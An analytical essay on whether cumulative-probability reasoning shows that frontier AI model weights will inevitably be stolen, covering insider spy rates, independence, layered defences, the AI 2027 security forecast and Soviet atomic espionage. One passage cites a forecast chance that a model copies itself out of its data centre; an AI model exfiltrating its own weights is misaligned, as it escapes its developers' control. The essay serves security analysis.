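# Cumulative-probability arguments for the theft of AI model weights: employees, copies and years

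## What the argument says and the arithmetic behind it

A cumulative-probability argument starts from a small chance that something happens on one occasion and concludes that, over enough occasions, it will almost certainly happen at least once. Some people who work on AI security apply this reasoning to the theft of AI models, because a leading AI company has a large staff, keeps many copies of each model and has to guard them for years. They argue, for example, that although any one employee is very unlikely to pass a model to a foreign state, sooner or later one of thousands will. The mathematics is elementary, but whether it applies usefully to AI companies depends on how small the chance is and whether the occasions are independent.

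### Weights, thieves and security levels

The target of the theft is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a model as "just a large file of numbers on a server". Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model.

A model's weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. The standard study of the subject, *Securing AI Model Weights* by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (word fragments) with a finished model. A thief also escapes the company's controls, because the monitoring runs on the company's servers and a little further training removes the model's refusals.

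A state might want weights to avoid the cost and years of work of developing its own model. Aschenbrenner's worst case is a rival that steals a model capable of doing AI research and uses it to catch up at once. Another motive is misuse. Companies replace their models quickly, but a model that can help build a weapon can still do so after its successor comes out.

RAND sorts attackers into five grades of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation, and pairs each grade with a security level meant to stop attackers of that grade.

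| Attackers | Rough scale of one operation | Level meant to stop them |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but existing access | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations of leading state agencies and their peers | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
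| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reproduces both scales unchanged but calls the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5.

RAND's definitions allow some attacks to succeed even at the matching security level. An SL4 system "can likely thwart most" OC4 operations, and RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 such operations a year. For SL5, which RAND judged out of reach in 2024, the claim is only that it could plausibly be said to stop most top-priority operations. Cumulative arguments rely on the operations that are not stopped. If an SL4 company has a 90% chance of stopping each OC4 operation and a state makes twenty independent attempts, the state has an 88% chance of succeeding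 at least once.

RAND's experts scored how feasible each of 38 kinds of attack would be for each grade of attacker. RAND notes that the scores describe a single operation, so many attempts have a higher aggregate chance of success. The scores can't be read as chances of theft, however, because they run from 1 to 5, assume an average technology company with SL1 protection, and count an attack as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the weights aren't stolen.

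### The argument in four premises

Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, gives the clearest numerical statement of the argument in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Nevo doubts that any chief executive has 50 employees whom they could trust, with 98% confidence each, not to steal the weights. Even if one did, and all 50 could read the weights in full, the chance that none leaked them would be 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves an almost two-thirds chance of a leak.

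Spelled out, the reasoning has four premises:

1. Each opportunity (a person with access, a copy of the weights, a year of exposure) carries some chance of theft above zero.
2. There are a great many opportunities.
3. The opportunities are independent: the outcome of one tells you nothing about the outcome of another.
4. One success is enough, because nobody can recall a copied file.

Therefore theft at some point is close to certain.

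The fourth premise holds as long as the stolen model is worth having. The first is true but nearly useless, because "above zero" could mean one in fifty or one in fifty million. People who make the argument rarely state the third premise.

The second premise multiplies employees, copies and years, which involves some double counting. "Employees" here means everyone with authorised access, including contractors and the staff of cloud companies. Copies sit mainly in data centres, though the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says some researchers still keep weights on their own laptops. A badly guarded copy adds a lot to the risk, because it can expose the weights however well the company protects the others. But a thousand employees and fifty copies do not make fifty thousand opportunities for theft, because a dishonest employee needs only one copy, and the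 other forty-nine add little to the danger from that person. It makes more sense to multiply employees by years, which gives person-years, but these are not independent either, because an employee's four honest years are evidence about how they will behave in the fifth.

Nevo calls the estimate "somewhat simplistic" and uses it to recommend giving fewer people full access to the weights, not to conclude that theft is inevitable. By his account, hundreds of people had access in 2024, even at the labs that took security most seriously. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether companies should cut this number to the low tens. Some held that weights cannot be secure otherwise, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

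A lab can also lower the probability of theft that the argument assigns to each person, without reducing the number of people with access. Nevo suggests letting researchers run whatever code they like on a secure server that sends back perhaps 100 bits per second. At that rate, copying a single terabyte off the server would take about 2,500 years.

### From one chance to many

Let p be the chance that one opportunity leads to theft, and N the number of opportunities. The chance that a given opportunity does not lead to theft is 1 − p. If the opportunities are independent, the chance that none of them does is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − p)^N. At least one theft is the only alternative to none, so

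P(at least one theft) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If the chances differ from person to person, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N).

A simpler version is accurate whenever p is small. The natural logarithm of 1 − p is then very nearly −p, so the logarithm of (1 − p)^N is very nearly −Np, which gives

P(at least one theft) ≈ 1 − exp(−Np).

N and p now appear only as a product, Np, which is the expected number of thefts. If the chances are independent, this product almost completely determines the probability of at least one theft.

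| Chance per opportunity (p) | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99.996% | over 99.999% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Entries along each diagonal of the table are nearly the same because they have the same Np. For example, a hundred people at 1 in 100 and a thousand people at 1 in 1,000 both give 63%, since Np is 1 in both cases. When Np is well below 1, the cumulative chance is roughly equal to Np. It passes 50% when Np reaches about 0.7, and 95% when Np reaches 3.

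Having ten thousand employees does not by itself make theft likely. Ten thousand opportunities can mean a 9.5% chance of theft or near certainty, depending on the probability of each. Someone who thinks a company with 1,000 insiders is 95% likely to lose its weights through one of them, and who treats the insiders as independent, must believe that each has about a 1 in 330 chance of being the thief. For a 50% chance of loss, the figure is about 1 in 1,400. One can ask for evidence of these per-person probabilities. Nevo's 2% is a judgement about how well an executive can know fifty colleagues, not a measured frequency. It also has no stated period, and 2% per year is a much higher risk than 2% over a career.

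### The yearly theft rate

Exposure over time is easier to model with a rate than with a count of opportunities. The yearly theft rate, r, is the expected number of successful thefts per year. If thefts occur independently and r stays constant, the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − exp(−rT), which is the formula above with rT in place of Np. A rate of 0.1 (one expected theft per decade) gives an 18% chance over two years and 63% over ten.

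If the yearly rate of theft is constant, the chance of at least one theft approaches certainty as the years pass. But real rates change as security improves or decays and foreign interest grows. The chance then depends on the sum of the yearly rates, and if the rate falls fast enough, that sum stays finite and theft never becomes certain. For example, if a company's rate starts at 0.2 and halves every year, the rates add up to 0.4 over all future time, and the chance of a theft ever happening is 33%.

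If thefts come in bursts, putting the expected, or average, number of thefts into the formula overstates the chance that a company suffers any theft. For example, an intruder with a foothold (lasting unauthorised access to a network) might take five models in one year, which adds five to the number of thefts but involves only one break-in.

### What independence does to the answer

If a company has a thousand employees and each independently has a 0.1% chance of being a spy, the chance that at least one is a spy is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

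If the thousand employees are independent, the chance that at least one is compromised is 63%. If they are all compromised together or not at all, the chance drops to 0.1%, because a thousand people who always do the same thing amount to one opportunity. This is far-fetched for loyalty but less so for computer accounts, where one flaw in a shared login system could let an attacker act as any employee. If a foreign agency always recruits exactly one employee, picked at random, each employee still has a 0.1% chance of being the spy, but the chance that the company has one is 100%.

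In all three cases, every employee carries the same risk and the expected number of spies is exactly one. The cases differ only in how the individual chances depend on one another, and this changes the probability of having at least one spy from one in a thousand to certainty.

Two limits hold whether or not the thefts are independent. The chance of at least one theft is at least the largest single chance, since that theft alone would be enough, and at most the sum of all the chances (or 100%, if the sum is larger), since the sum counts every possible theft at least once. The all-or-none company is at the lower limit, and the agency that always recruits one person is at the upper. For Nevo's fifty employees, the limits are 2% and 100%, and assuming independence gives 64%.

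With a thousand people at 1 in 100,000 each, the upper limit is 1%, and no pattern of recruitment can raise the total above that. If Np is small, the sceptic is right whether or not the individual risks are independent. A large Np doesn't settle the question, because the lower limit may still be tiny. For the upper limit to hold, p has to include every way in which that person's access could lead to theft. If p covers only willing betrayal, the chance that someone hijacks the person's account has to be added separately.

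Uncertainty about p has the same effect as a shared cause. Suppose you think it 90% likely that each of 1,000 employees has a 1 in 100,000 chance of stealing the weights, and 10% likely that intelligence services are far better than you supposed and the chance is 1 in 100. Your average p is about 1 in 1,000, and putting that into the formula gives 64%. The correct method is to calculate the total under each hypothesis and then average the totals, which gives 11%. Your judgements about the employees are not independent, because if you are wrong about one you are probably wrong about all of them. Nevo's 98% is open to this objection, because it expresses confidence, and an executive who misjudges what bribery or extortion can achieve has misjudged it for all fifty people.

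### One weak point or every layer

In the calculations so far, a single failure is enough for theft. Engineers call this a series system, like a chain that breaks when any link breaks. Defences are often parallel systems, which fail only when every layer fails. For example, a thief may have to get past a login system, then encryption, then a limit on outgoing data to steal the weights.

Positive correlation lowers the chance that at least one employee leaks the weights, but raises the chance that every layer of defence fails. If two employees each have a 10% chance of leaking, the chance of a leak is 19% if they act independently and 10% if they always act alike. If two layers of defence each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1% if they fail independently and ten times higher, 10%, if they always fail together.

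Esary, Proschan and Walkup proved the general result in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application* (1966). They call a set of components "associated" if any two measures that never fall when a component improves have a covariance of zero or more. Loosely, learning that some components work never makes the others less likely to work. The chance that all the components in an associated set work is at least as high as it would be if they were independent, and so is the chance that they all fail. Huseby and Dahl restate this for lifetimes in *STK3405*, a course at the University of Oslo. Positive dependence helps a series system, which lasts as long as its shortest-lived part, and hurts a parallel system, which lasts as long as its longest-lived part. The theorem does not cover the agency that recruits one person and stops. In that case, learning that one employee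 is a spy clears all the others, and this negative dependence pushed the risk up.

RAND's benchmarks call for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer failed one time in ten and the failures were independent, all the layers would fail together 1 time in 100 at SL3, 1 in 10,000 at SL4 and 1 in 100 million at SL5. The last figure is far too low if there is even a 1% chance of a common cause of failure, such as an administrator whose credentials open all eight layers, because the system then fails at least 1% of the time however many layers the company adds. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, warns that common-cause failures can be a major cause of failure in highly redundant systems. Nevo makes a similar point about zero-days, software flaws that the defender does not yet know about. Three layers work well against an attacker with one or two zero-days,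 but a state that holds 50 or 100 may be able to break through all three using the same stockpile.

An AI company combines both structures. There are many routes to the weights, any of which will do, and each route has several layers, all of which must fail. Imagine 100 routes with two layers each, where every layer has a 1% chance of failing:

- If everything is independent, each route fails 1 time in 10,000, and the chance of theft is about 1%.
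- If the two layers on each route always fail together, but the routes remain independent of one another, the chance is 63%.
- If all the layers on all the routes fail together, it is back to 1%.

Dependence between the chances can lower or raise the total, so objecting that they "aren't independent" is not enough to answer the cumulative argument. The total is lower if different routes tend to succeed or fail together, and higher if the layers of defence on one route tend to fail together. A single stolen password can cause both effects.

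## The thousand-person company: spies among an AI lab's own staff

In the 2023 podcast interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei whether a spy could steal the recipe for a model, as spies once stole the blueprint for the atomic bomb. Amodei replied that some parts of the recipe are as short as a one-line equation, and that the best defence is to limit how many people know each part. He said that "if you're a 1000 person company and everyone knows every secret", he could guarantee both a leaker and a spy.

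He gave no figures, but if his guarantee means a 95% chance of at least one spy, then, assuming independence, each of the thousand employees has about a 0.3% chance of being one. If it means a 99% chance, the figure is 0.46%. These rates and all the headcounts below cover only the company's own employees, not contractors or the staff of cloud companies.

Anthropic had about 150 employees when Amodei said this. At the same two rates, the chance that at least one was a spy was 36% or 50%, so he could not have given the guarantee for his own company. When Patel asked whether Anthropic could stop a state that made stealing its model weights a top priority, he answered, "No. They would succeed."

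### What limiting knowledge achieves

Amodei's guarantee applies to a company where everyone knows everything, an arrangement he was arguing against. Anthropic had recently begun to limit knowledge of each of its "compute multipliers" to the people who needed it. These are design improvements that make training more efficient and so work like extra computers. Very few employees could leak all of these secrets, though many could leak one.

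Suppose a company of 1,000 has 20 such secrets, and each employee has a 0.3% chance of being a spy. The company splits its staff into 20 groups of 50, and each group knows one secret. The chance of a spy somewhere in the company is still 95%. But the chance that a spy knows any given secret is only 14%, and on average the company loses about three secrets instead of all 20. Adding ten managers who know everything would add only about a 3% chance of losing all 20 at once.

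Splitting knowledge up like this works less well for weights than for training tricks, where a researcher can know one and not the other nineteen. Anyone who can read the whole weights file can take the whole model, so the remedy is to give fewer people read access, as Nevo recommended.

### The insider counts in AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI takes over most AI research by 2027 while the United States and China race each other. Its supplement *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how many spies each country has inside the other's leading AI company. The American company has the made-up name OpenBrain.

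Dean counts only "privileged access employees". These are people with authorised access to more than a tenth (about a page) of the 20 kilobytes of sensitive text from the past 30 days that would be most useful to a rival. Employees in this group are compromised if they are actively leaking to the other side, either as spies or under coercion.

The first three columns below give Dean's forecast for OpenBrain. The other two are calculated from it, and the chance assumes that employees are independent.

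| Date | Privileged employees | Compromised | Share | Chance of at least one at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 99.3% |
| December 2025 | 1,500 | 10 | 0.67% | 99.996% |
| December 2026 | 2,000 | 20 | 1% | over 99.999% |
| April 2027 | 300 | 3 | 1% | 95% |
| August 2027 | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 63% |
| December 2027 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The starting share of 0.5% is Dean's estimate of how common spies were among the thousand most important people in the Manhattan Project. The share doubles by 2026 because Dean expects foreign interest to grow.

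Dean's final figure is zero because Dean predicts that the last spy will lose access when the company cuts the group from 200 to 100. If the company chose those 100 without knowing who the spy was, the spy would have a 50% chance of keeping access. The spy rates give no reason to expect zero either. If each person has a 0.5% chance of being a spy, a group of 100 has a 39% chance of including at least one. At the peak rate of 1%, the chance is 63% for 100 people and 87% for 200.

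### What the security professionals thought

Dean supports these numbers with two small polls of people who attended AI security events. At a workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, 27 of 30 participants answered. Of these, 21 (78%) agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030, four were neutral and two disagreed. The question covered theft by any route, so the answers are only weak evidence about theft by employees.

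In the second poll, from January 2025, ten people estimated the chance that a hypothetical government project with 200 top AI researchers, selected to keep spies out, would still contain at least one foreign spy or coerced person. The result was 51% for an American project and 32% for a Chinese one.

If the researchers are independent, 51% for 200 people means about 0.36% each. Dean's 0.5% is higher, perhaps because a private company selects its staff less strictly than the project in the question. The 0.36% also falls within the range implied by Amodei's guarantee. I would not make much of the agreement, since ten people at a security event are a small sample and probably worry about spies more than most.

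It is also unclear how to extend the 51% to a larger staff. If each person independently has a 0.36% chance of being a spy, a staff of a thousand has a 97% chance of including one. But the participants may have been unsure whether Chinese intelligence can get anyone through the selection at all. In that case, the chance for a thousand people is not much higher than for 200.

### Whether cutting the number of insiders helps

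If each person's risk stays the same, cutting access from 1,000 people to 100 cuts the expected number of spies tenfold. A foreign agency can respond, though, by concentrating on the hundred who remain. Restricting access will slow an agency that wants one source and has the means to get one, but the chance of a spy won't fall in proportion.

Dean allows for this. In the forecast, tighter control of employees and greater Chinese effort roughly cancel out for a while, so the compromised share stays about the same as the staff shrinks. I think this is more realistic than assuming a fixed risk per person regardless of what the agency does. A company can also watch a hundred people far more closely than two thousand.

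OpenBrain can do without most of its researchers in 2027 only because AI does their work, but the weights could also be lost if the AI copies itself out of the data centre. Dean puts the chance that OpenBrain's best model could do this at 1% in April 2027 and 30% in December. Over the same months, the forecast number of human spies falls from three to zero.

### The forecast and the real companies in 2026

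Anthropic has grown much faster than the fictional company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that Anthropic's registration filing lists about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Dean's privileged group only doubles between December 2024 and December 2026. The two counts measure different things, because many of the 5,300 presumably work in sales, finance and other jobs without access to research secrets.

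But the early figures are too high for Anthropic. Dean assumed that at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, around 1,000 employees could interact with model weights in their daily research in December 2024. Anthropic didn't have that many employees. Nevo's estimate of hundreds of people with access fits better. If 300 people have access, the chance of at least one spy is 78% at Dean's rate of 0.5% and 66% at the rate implied by the poll.

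How much Anthropic's growth matters depends on the rate one started with:

- At 0.3% per person, the chance of a spy somewhere on the staff was already 94% with 940 employees, and is now practically 100%.
- At 1 in 10,000, it has risen from 9% to 41%.
- At 1 in 100,000, it has risen from about 1% to 5%.

Someone who thinks Anthropic probably has no spy among its 5,300 employees, and who treats each employee's chance of being a spy as independent of the others', must believe that this chance is below about 1 in 7,600 on average.

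Fast hiring could also raise the rate itself. At least four in five of Anthropic's employees joined after the end of 2024, so the company has known most of its staff for less than two years. But high pay makes employees harder to bribe. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, gives an average compensation cost of $106,920 per employee per month, or nearly $1.3 million a year. RAND's OC3 attackers, the criminal syndicates, have at most $1 million for a whole operation. A state can spend far more, and a high salary is little protection against threats to an employee's family. Bribes also needn't go to researchers. Dean thought in 2025 that $5,000 to an office cleaner might be enough to get important secrets.

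Nobody outside the companies can check the forecast of 20 compromised employees by the end of 2026, because a successful spy looks like any other employee. A lack of exposed spies would still be some evidence against it. If each of 20 spies independently had a 20% chance of public exposure in a year, the chance of at least one exposure would be about 99%. A single spy would have an 80% chance of staying hidden. A year without exposures would therefore be strong evidence against 20 spies but only weak evidence against one, unless companies secretly dismiss the spies they catch.

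Dean also expected American labs to do little about office and employee security before 2027. In the scenario, China steals the weights early that year. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda that draws on interviews and a workshop with leaders in industry, government and civil society, is consistent with Dean's expectation. It lists the vetting of staff with access to sensitive AI capabilities among the things that companies and governments still need to develop.

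### Secrets are much smaller than weights

Dean's spy counts concern algorithmic secrets, the ideas and code that make training work. Dean defines a compromised employee as one who is already leaking them. The 99.3% for December 2024 is therefore the chance that secrets are leaking, not the chance that someone steals the weights.

Secrets can be far smaller than model weights. Dean counts the loss of one kilobyte, a paragraph or two, as a serious theft of secrets, and puts a frontier model at 2 terabytes in December 2024 and 8 terabytes in December 2026. Dean describes the bandwidth needed for secrets as "around a million times lower", but 2 terabytes is two billion times one kilobyte. An employee can memorise a kilobyte and walk out with it, or take it to a new job at a rival.

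Some defences therefore protect weights but not secrets. At 100 bits per second, the rate of Nevo's secure server, sending out one kilobyte takes 80 seconds, while 8 terabytes would take about 20,000 years.

In early 2025, Amodei was particularly worried about "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", as he put it in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an event at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He was sure that people were trying to steal these secrets and said that they "may be succeeding".

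### From a spy to stolen weights

For a spy on the staff to cause a theft of weights, four more things have to happen.

First, the spy needs access to the full weights. Most employees don't have it, but an agency will try to recruit people who do, so a spy may be much more likely to have access than the average employee.

Theft also requires the spy to try, which isn't certain because an agency with a good source inside a lab risks losing that source. A spy who passes on a kilobyte a month may go undetected for years, but copying several terabytes risks immediate exposure. Amodei told Patel that attacks also do diplomatic damage and use up resources that are scarce even for states. Anthropic aimed to make an attack cost more than training a model from scratch, but he said in 2023 that it had not yet achieved this.

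The spy must then get past the controls on the weights themselves, such as logins, alarms and approval by a second person, and finally get a very large file out. This is harder than leaking text, but it doesn't require a fast connection. Dean describes a thief in December 2026 moving 2.5 terabytes a month, which is about 8 megabits per second, slower than many home internet connections. That transfer could easily go unnoticed among the answers a data centre sends to millions of users, unless the company limits or closely monitors outgoing traffic. Dean calls restricting outgoing connections the main challenge in reaching the third security level. Limiting network traffic also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive, and Amodei mentioned thieves entering a data centre as one of the more expensive forms of attack.

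This example uses Dean's 20 compromised employees for one year. The chance given for each step is invented and assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

| Step | Tight controls | Loose controls |
|---|---|---|
| The spy can read the full weights | 10% | 50% |
| The spy tries to take them that year | 30% | 50% |
| The spy gets past the access controls | 20% | 50% |
| The spy gets the whole file out | 20% | 50% |
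| All four, for one spy | 0.12% | 6.25% |
| At least one theft by 20 independent spies | 2.4% | 72% |

Both companies have 20 spies, but the tightly controlled one has a 2.4% chance of losing its weights that year and the other a 72% chance. If an agency recruits only people who can read the weights, the chance that a spy can read them rises to 100%, and the tightly controlled company's risk rises to 21%.

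All the spies face the same controls, so their chances of success are not independent. If the last two steps work either for every spy or for none, the loosely controlled company's risk drops from 72% to 25%, because the controls stop all 20 spies three times in four. The tightly controlled company's risk falls only from 2.4% to 1.8%.

Dean's scenario also implies a rate. OpenBrain has 5 compromised employees at the end of 2024, 10 a year later and 20 a year after that, which adds up to roughly 22 spy-years before China first steals the weights. Even if one of these spies was responsible, that is one theft per 22 spy-years, or 4% to 5% per spy per year. This is close to the loose column, but it comes from a scenario, so it shows only what Dean found plausible. Even in a forecast this pessimistic about spies, the company employs them for two years before China steals a model.

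The chain also leaves out spies who help outside hackers steal the weights. An employee with no access to the weights can still tell hackers how the network is laid out, or plug in a device that gives them a foothold in it. The number of employees who can read the weights matters less in that case.

Several of the priorities that Gekker and colleagues collected would target later steps in a theft rather than the number of spies. Their participants ranked a national deterrence strategy, which would make a state less willing to try, as the most important. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while a computer is processing it, came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights came eighth. Staff vetting did not make the top ten. This order makes sense for weights if a large lab will probably have a spy whatever it does, but following it would leave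 the secrets that an employee can memorise almost as exposed as before.

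## Soviet spies at Los Alamos: how many, and how independent

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War with British help, is the best-documented case of a foreign state penetrating a large secret project. Dean based the 0.5% starting rate for spies in AI labs on it. Declassified FBI files, decoded Soviet cables and notes from the archives of the KGB, the Soviet security service, now allow a rough count of the spies. The rate is harder to estimate because it depends on which workers are included in the total. In this section, "insiders" means all the project's workers, including soldiers and contractors' staff.

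### The known spies

Historians accept that at least seven Soviet sources worked inside the American atomic bomb project. Four worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, identified the fourth, Oscar Seborer, and Los Alamos National Laboratory now names the same four. The historian John Earl Haynes told most of the recruitment stories below in the Nuclear Museum's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017). The GRU, Soviet military intelligence, competed with the KGB and often kept its sources secret from it. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, was the project's main site for enriching uranium.

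| Spy | Post | Route into spying | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Senior physicist at Los Alamos, from the British delegation | Volunteered in Britain through the Communist Party | Confessed in 1950, after codebreakers read cables about him |
| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist at Los Alamos | Volunteered at 19, while on leave in 1944 | Under FBI suspicion by the early 1950s; public in 1995 |
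| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | Through his wife and his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg | Confessed in 1950 |
| Oscar Seborer | Army technician at Oak Ridge, then Los Alamos | With his brothers, through a family friend at the Soviet trading company in New York | Known to the FBI by 1955; public in 2019 |
| George Koval | Army technician in radiation safety at Oak Ridge and in Ohio | Already a GRU agent when the Army drafted him | Public in 2007 |
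| Russell McNutt | Engineer at Kellex, which designed Oak Ridge's largest uranium plant | Through Julius Rosenberg, a friend from student days | Public in 2009 |
| Clarence Hiskey | Chemist at Columbia University, then in Chicago | Through a GRU officer, by early 1942 | Removed by the Army in 1944 |

Seven is a minimum. It leaves out Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who spied on the allied work in Canada, because the staff figures below don't cover Canada. It also leaves out Joseph Weinberg, a Berkeley physicist who gave notes on the project to a Communist organiser. The FBI had bugged the organiser's house, and Weinberg lost his place on the project. Some cover names in the decoded cables have still not been identified, and Haynes says that historians know almost nothing about the GRU's operations. But Klehr and Haynes dismiss "Perseus", a supposed Los Alamos spy whom historians sought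 for years, as a Russian invention to protect Hall.

The number of publicly known Los Alamos spies rose from zero to two in 1950, to three in 1995 and to four in 2019. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that the project's own security force found none of them, although it listened to telephone calls and read the mail. A rate estimated from exposed spies would have been zero in 1949 and half of today's figure in 1990.

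### Seven spies out of how many?

The Manhattan Project's workforce is usually given as about 125,000, but that was its peak in mid-1944. Several times as many people worked on the project over its life because turnover was so high, at 17% to 20% a month among construction workers. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses a once-secret personnel report to put total hires at about 485,000 by August 1945 and about 610,000 by the end of 1946.

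Los Alamos had at most a couple of thousand contractor staff, not counting soldiers, and two of the four spies there were soldiers. Adding about 1,800 Army technicians and the nearly 500 members of a second Army unit that Los Alamos National Laboratory describes brings the staff to roughly 4,000. According to a history text from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, more than 6,500 scientists and family members lived there by the end of the war.

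The last column of this table gives the chance of at least one spy among 1,000 people at each rate, if they are independent.

| Population | Size | Known spies | Share | Chance among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone hired by the end of 1946 | 610,000 | 7 | 0.0011% | 1.1% |
| Everyone hired by August 1945 | 485,000 | 7 | 0.0014% | 1.4% |
| Los Alamos residents, with families | 6,500 | 4 | 0.06% | 46% |
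| Los Alamos staff, with soldiers | about 4,000 | 4 | 0.1% | 63% |
| The best-informed thousand | 1,000 | 2 to 7 | 0.2% to 0.7% | 86% to 99.9% |

The same handful of spies gives rates that differ by a factor of about 600, depending on the denominator. The rates for the whole workforce are the least useful, since most of the project's workers had no secret worth stealing. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight*, only officials and top scientists knew what the project was for. Including construction workers at Oak Ridge in the denominator is like including salespeople when calculating the rate for an AI company.

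Nobody has listed the thousand best-informed people. Fuchs would certainly be on such a list, because he "knew as much as anyone about the implosion bomb", according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. (An implosion bomb uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium.) Hall probably belongs on it too, and perhaps Hiskey does. The three Army technicians are harder to place. They ranked far below the scientists, but some technicians had badges for the most restricted areas, and Greenglass made models of the explosive lenses that set off the plutonium.

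Dean's 0.5% would mean five spies among the thousand people. The three scientists plus McNutt and Greenglass make five, but Dean gives neither names nor a source. A stricter count, of only the three scientists, gives 0.3%. Dean's figures are also for a single date, and the seven were never all active at once, because the Army had removed Hiskey before Hall and Greenglass began spying.

The small numbers also make the rate uncertain. If spies arise independently and three are observed among a thousand people, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 0.06% to 0.9%. Any undiscovered spies would raise the estimate. So 0.5% is a reasonable guess at the order of magnitude, but we can't distinguish it from 0.1% or 1% using the Manhattan Project. If 300 people at an AI lab have access to the weights, the chance that at least one is a spy is 26% at a rate of 0.1% and 95% at a rate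 of 1%.

Official case counts don't narrow the range. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) quotes a declassified history that says counterintelligence agents handled over 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorised people, and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. A hundred spies among 485,000 workers would be 1 in 4,850, about fourteen times the rate from the seven known spies. But these cases were only suspected, and suspicion was a poor guide because the project's security force missed all four spies at its central laboratory.

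### How they came to spy

The four Los Alamos spies reached Soviet intelligence by different routes. Fuchs volunteered in Britain before he went to America. Hall volunteered after he arrived at Los Alamos and learned what the laboratory was building, and he had some trouble finding a Soviet intelligence officer. Greenglass was recruited through the Rosenbergs, and Seborer through a friend of his brothers. If the FBI had stopped any one of them in 1944, the other three could have carried on. The four therefore look largely independent of one another, as the cumulative argument assumes.

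Recruitment through family and friends also made the spies less independent of one another. Julius Rosenberg brought in both McNutt and Greenglass, so without him the Soviets would probably have had neither. Seborer was one of three brothers in the same small group of sources. Several of these people worked where they did by chance. The Army sent Greenglass's unit to Los Alamos and assigned Koval to the atomic project. Koval was a GRU agent who kept quiet about his engineering degree from Moscow.

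All seven were also communists. If communism had not appealed to educated people in the 1930s, probably none of them would have spied. Their chances of spying were close to independent only given this common cause, and a single project can't show how often such a cause is present, because everyone on its staff lived through the same decade.

Germany provides a rough comparison. It was at war with the United States, had its own atomic programme, and worried American counterintelligence more than any other country did. Yet Haynes knows of no successful German penetration of the project. German military intelligence was so inept that its radio operator in the United States was working for the FBI. The same workforce, in the same years, produced at least seven sources for the Soviet Union and no known sources for Germany. The chance that an employee turns spy therefore depends on which state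 is recruiting, how well it recruits and what it stands for, so no single figure applies to every state.

Deliberate approaches went badly for the KGB. In the early 1940s Moscow sent its New York office the names of leading American scientists to recruit, and the office recruited none of them. The KGB pursued Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, from 1941 to 1945 without success. He also turned down an approach on behalf of the GRU and reported it to the Army. The FBI and Army counterintelligence watched Martin Kamen, a chemist at Berkeley, have lunch with a KGB officer, and Kamen lost his job on the project. The KGB also spent years trying to recruit Hiskey, who kept putting it off because he already worked for the GRU.

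According to Haynes, the KGB's efforts inside the American project produced nothing from 1941 to 1943. In 1944 it gained McNutt, Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass as sources. A constant yearly rate would describe this poorly. The agency also had limited control over its sources. It wanted McNutt to move to Oak Ridge, where he would have seen more, but he had invested in a summer resort in New York State and did not move.

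The spies' chances of exposure also depended on one another. One KGB courier, Harry Gold, collected material from both Fuchs and Greenglass. After Fuchs confessed, the FBI found Gold, who led it to Greenglass, who named Rosenberg. Hall had a different courier, and the FBI never gathered enough evidence to charge him. Gold and the Greenglasses could not identify a photograph of the Seborers. Having four separate routes into Los Alamos gave the Soviets four chances to get a source and meant that one arrest could not expose everyone.

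### The Cambridge spies

Soviet recruits in Britain were less independent of one another. Kim Philby, Donald Maclean, Guy Burgess, Anthony Blunt and John Cairncross were all at Cambridge University during the 1930s, Blunt as a fellow and the others as students, and moved in its communist circles. Soviet intelligence recruited Philby in 1934, and he suggested Maclean and Burgess. Burgess helped recruit Blunt, and the two of them helped find Cairncross. Over the following years the five took jobs in the Foreign Office, the intelligence services and elsewhere in government.

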